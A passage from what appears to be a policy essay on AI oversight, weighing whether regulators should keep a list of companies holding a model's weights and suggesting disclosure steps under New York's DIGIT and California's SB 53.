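The fourth row, a list of every company with a copy of the weights, is harder. The list would help a regulator that had to order a model's withdrawal, but it would also be worth stealing, and a small state office may protect it less well than the developer would. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways for auditors to handle such material, such as letting only part of the team see it, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. A regulator could do the same and record only that its inspector had seen the list and when. In an emergency, though, it would have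 to go back to the developer for the list, when the developer might have most reason to delay.

New York's DIGIT could add the first two rows to its disclosure statement. California's Office of Emergency Services could at least ask developers to include in their quarterly summaries the registered name of the company that trained each internal model, though SB 53 doesn't clearly require them to do so.
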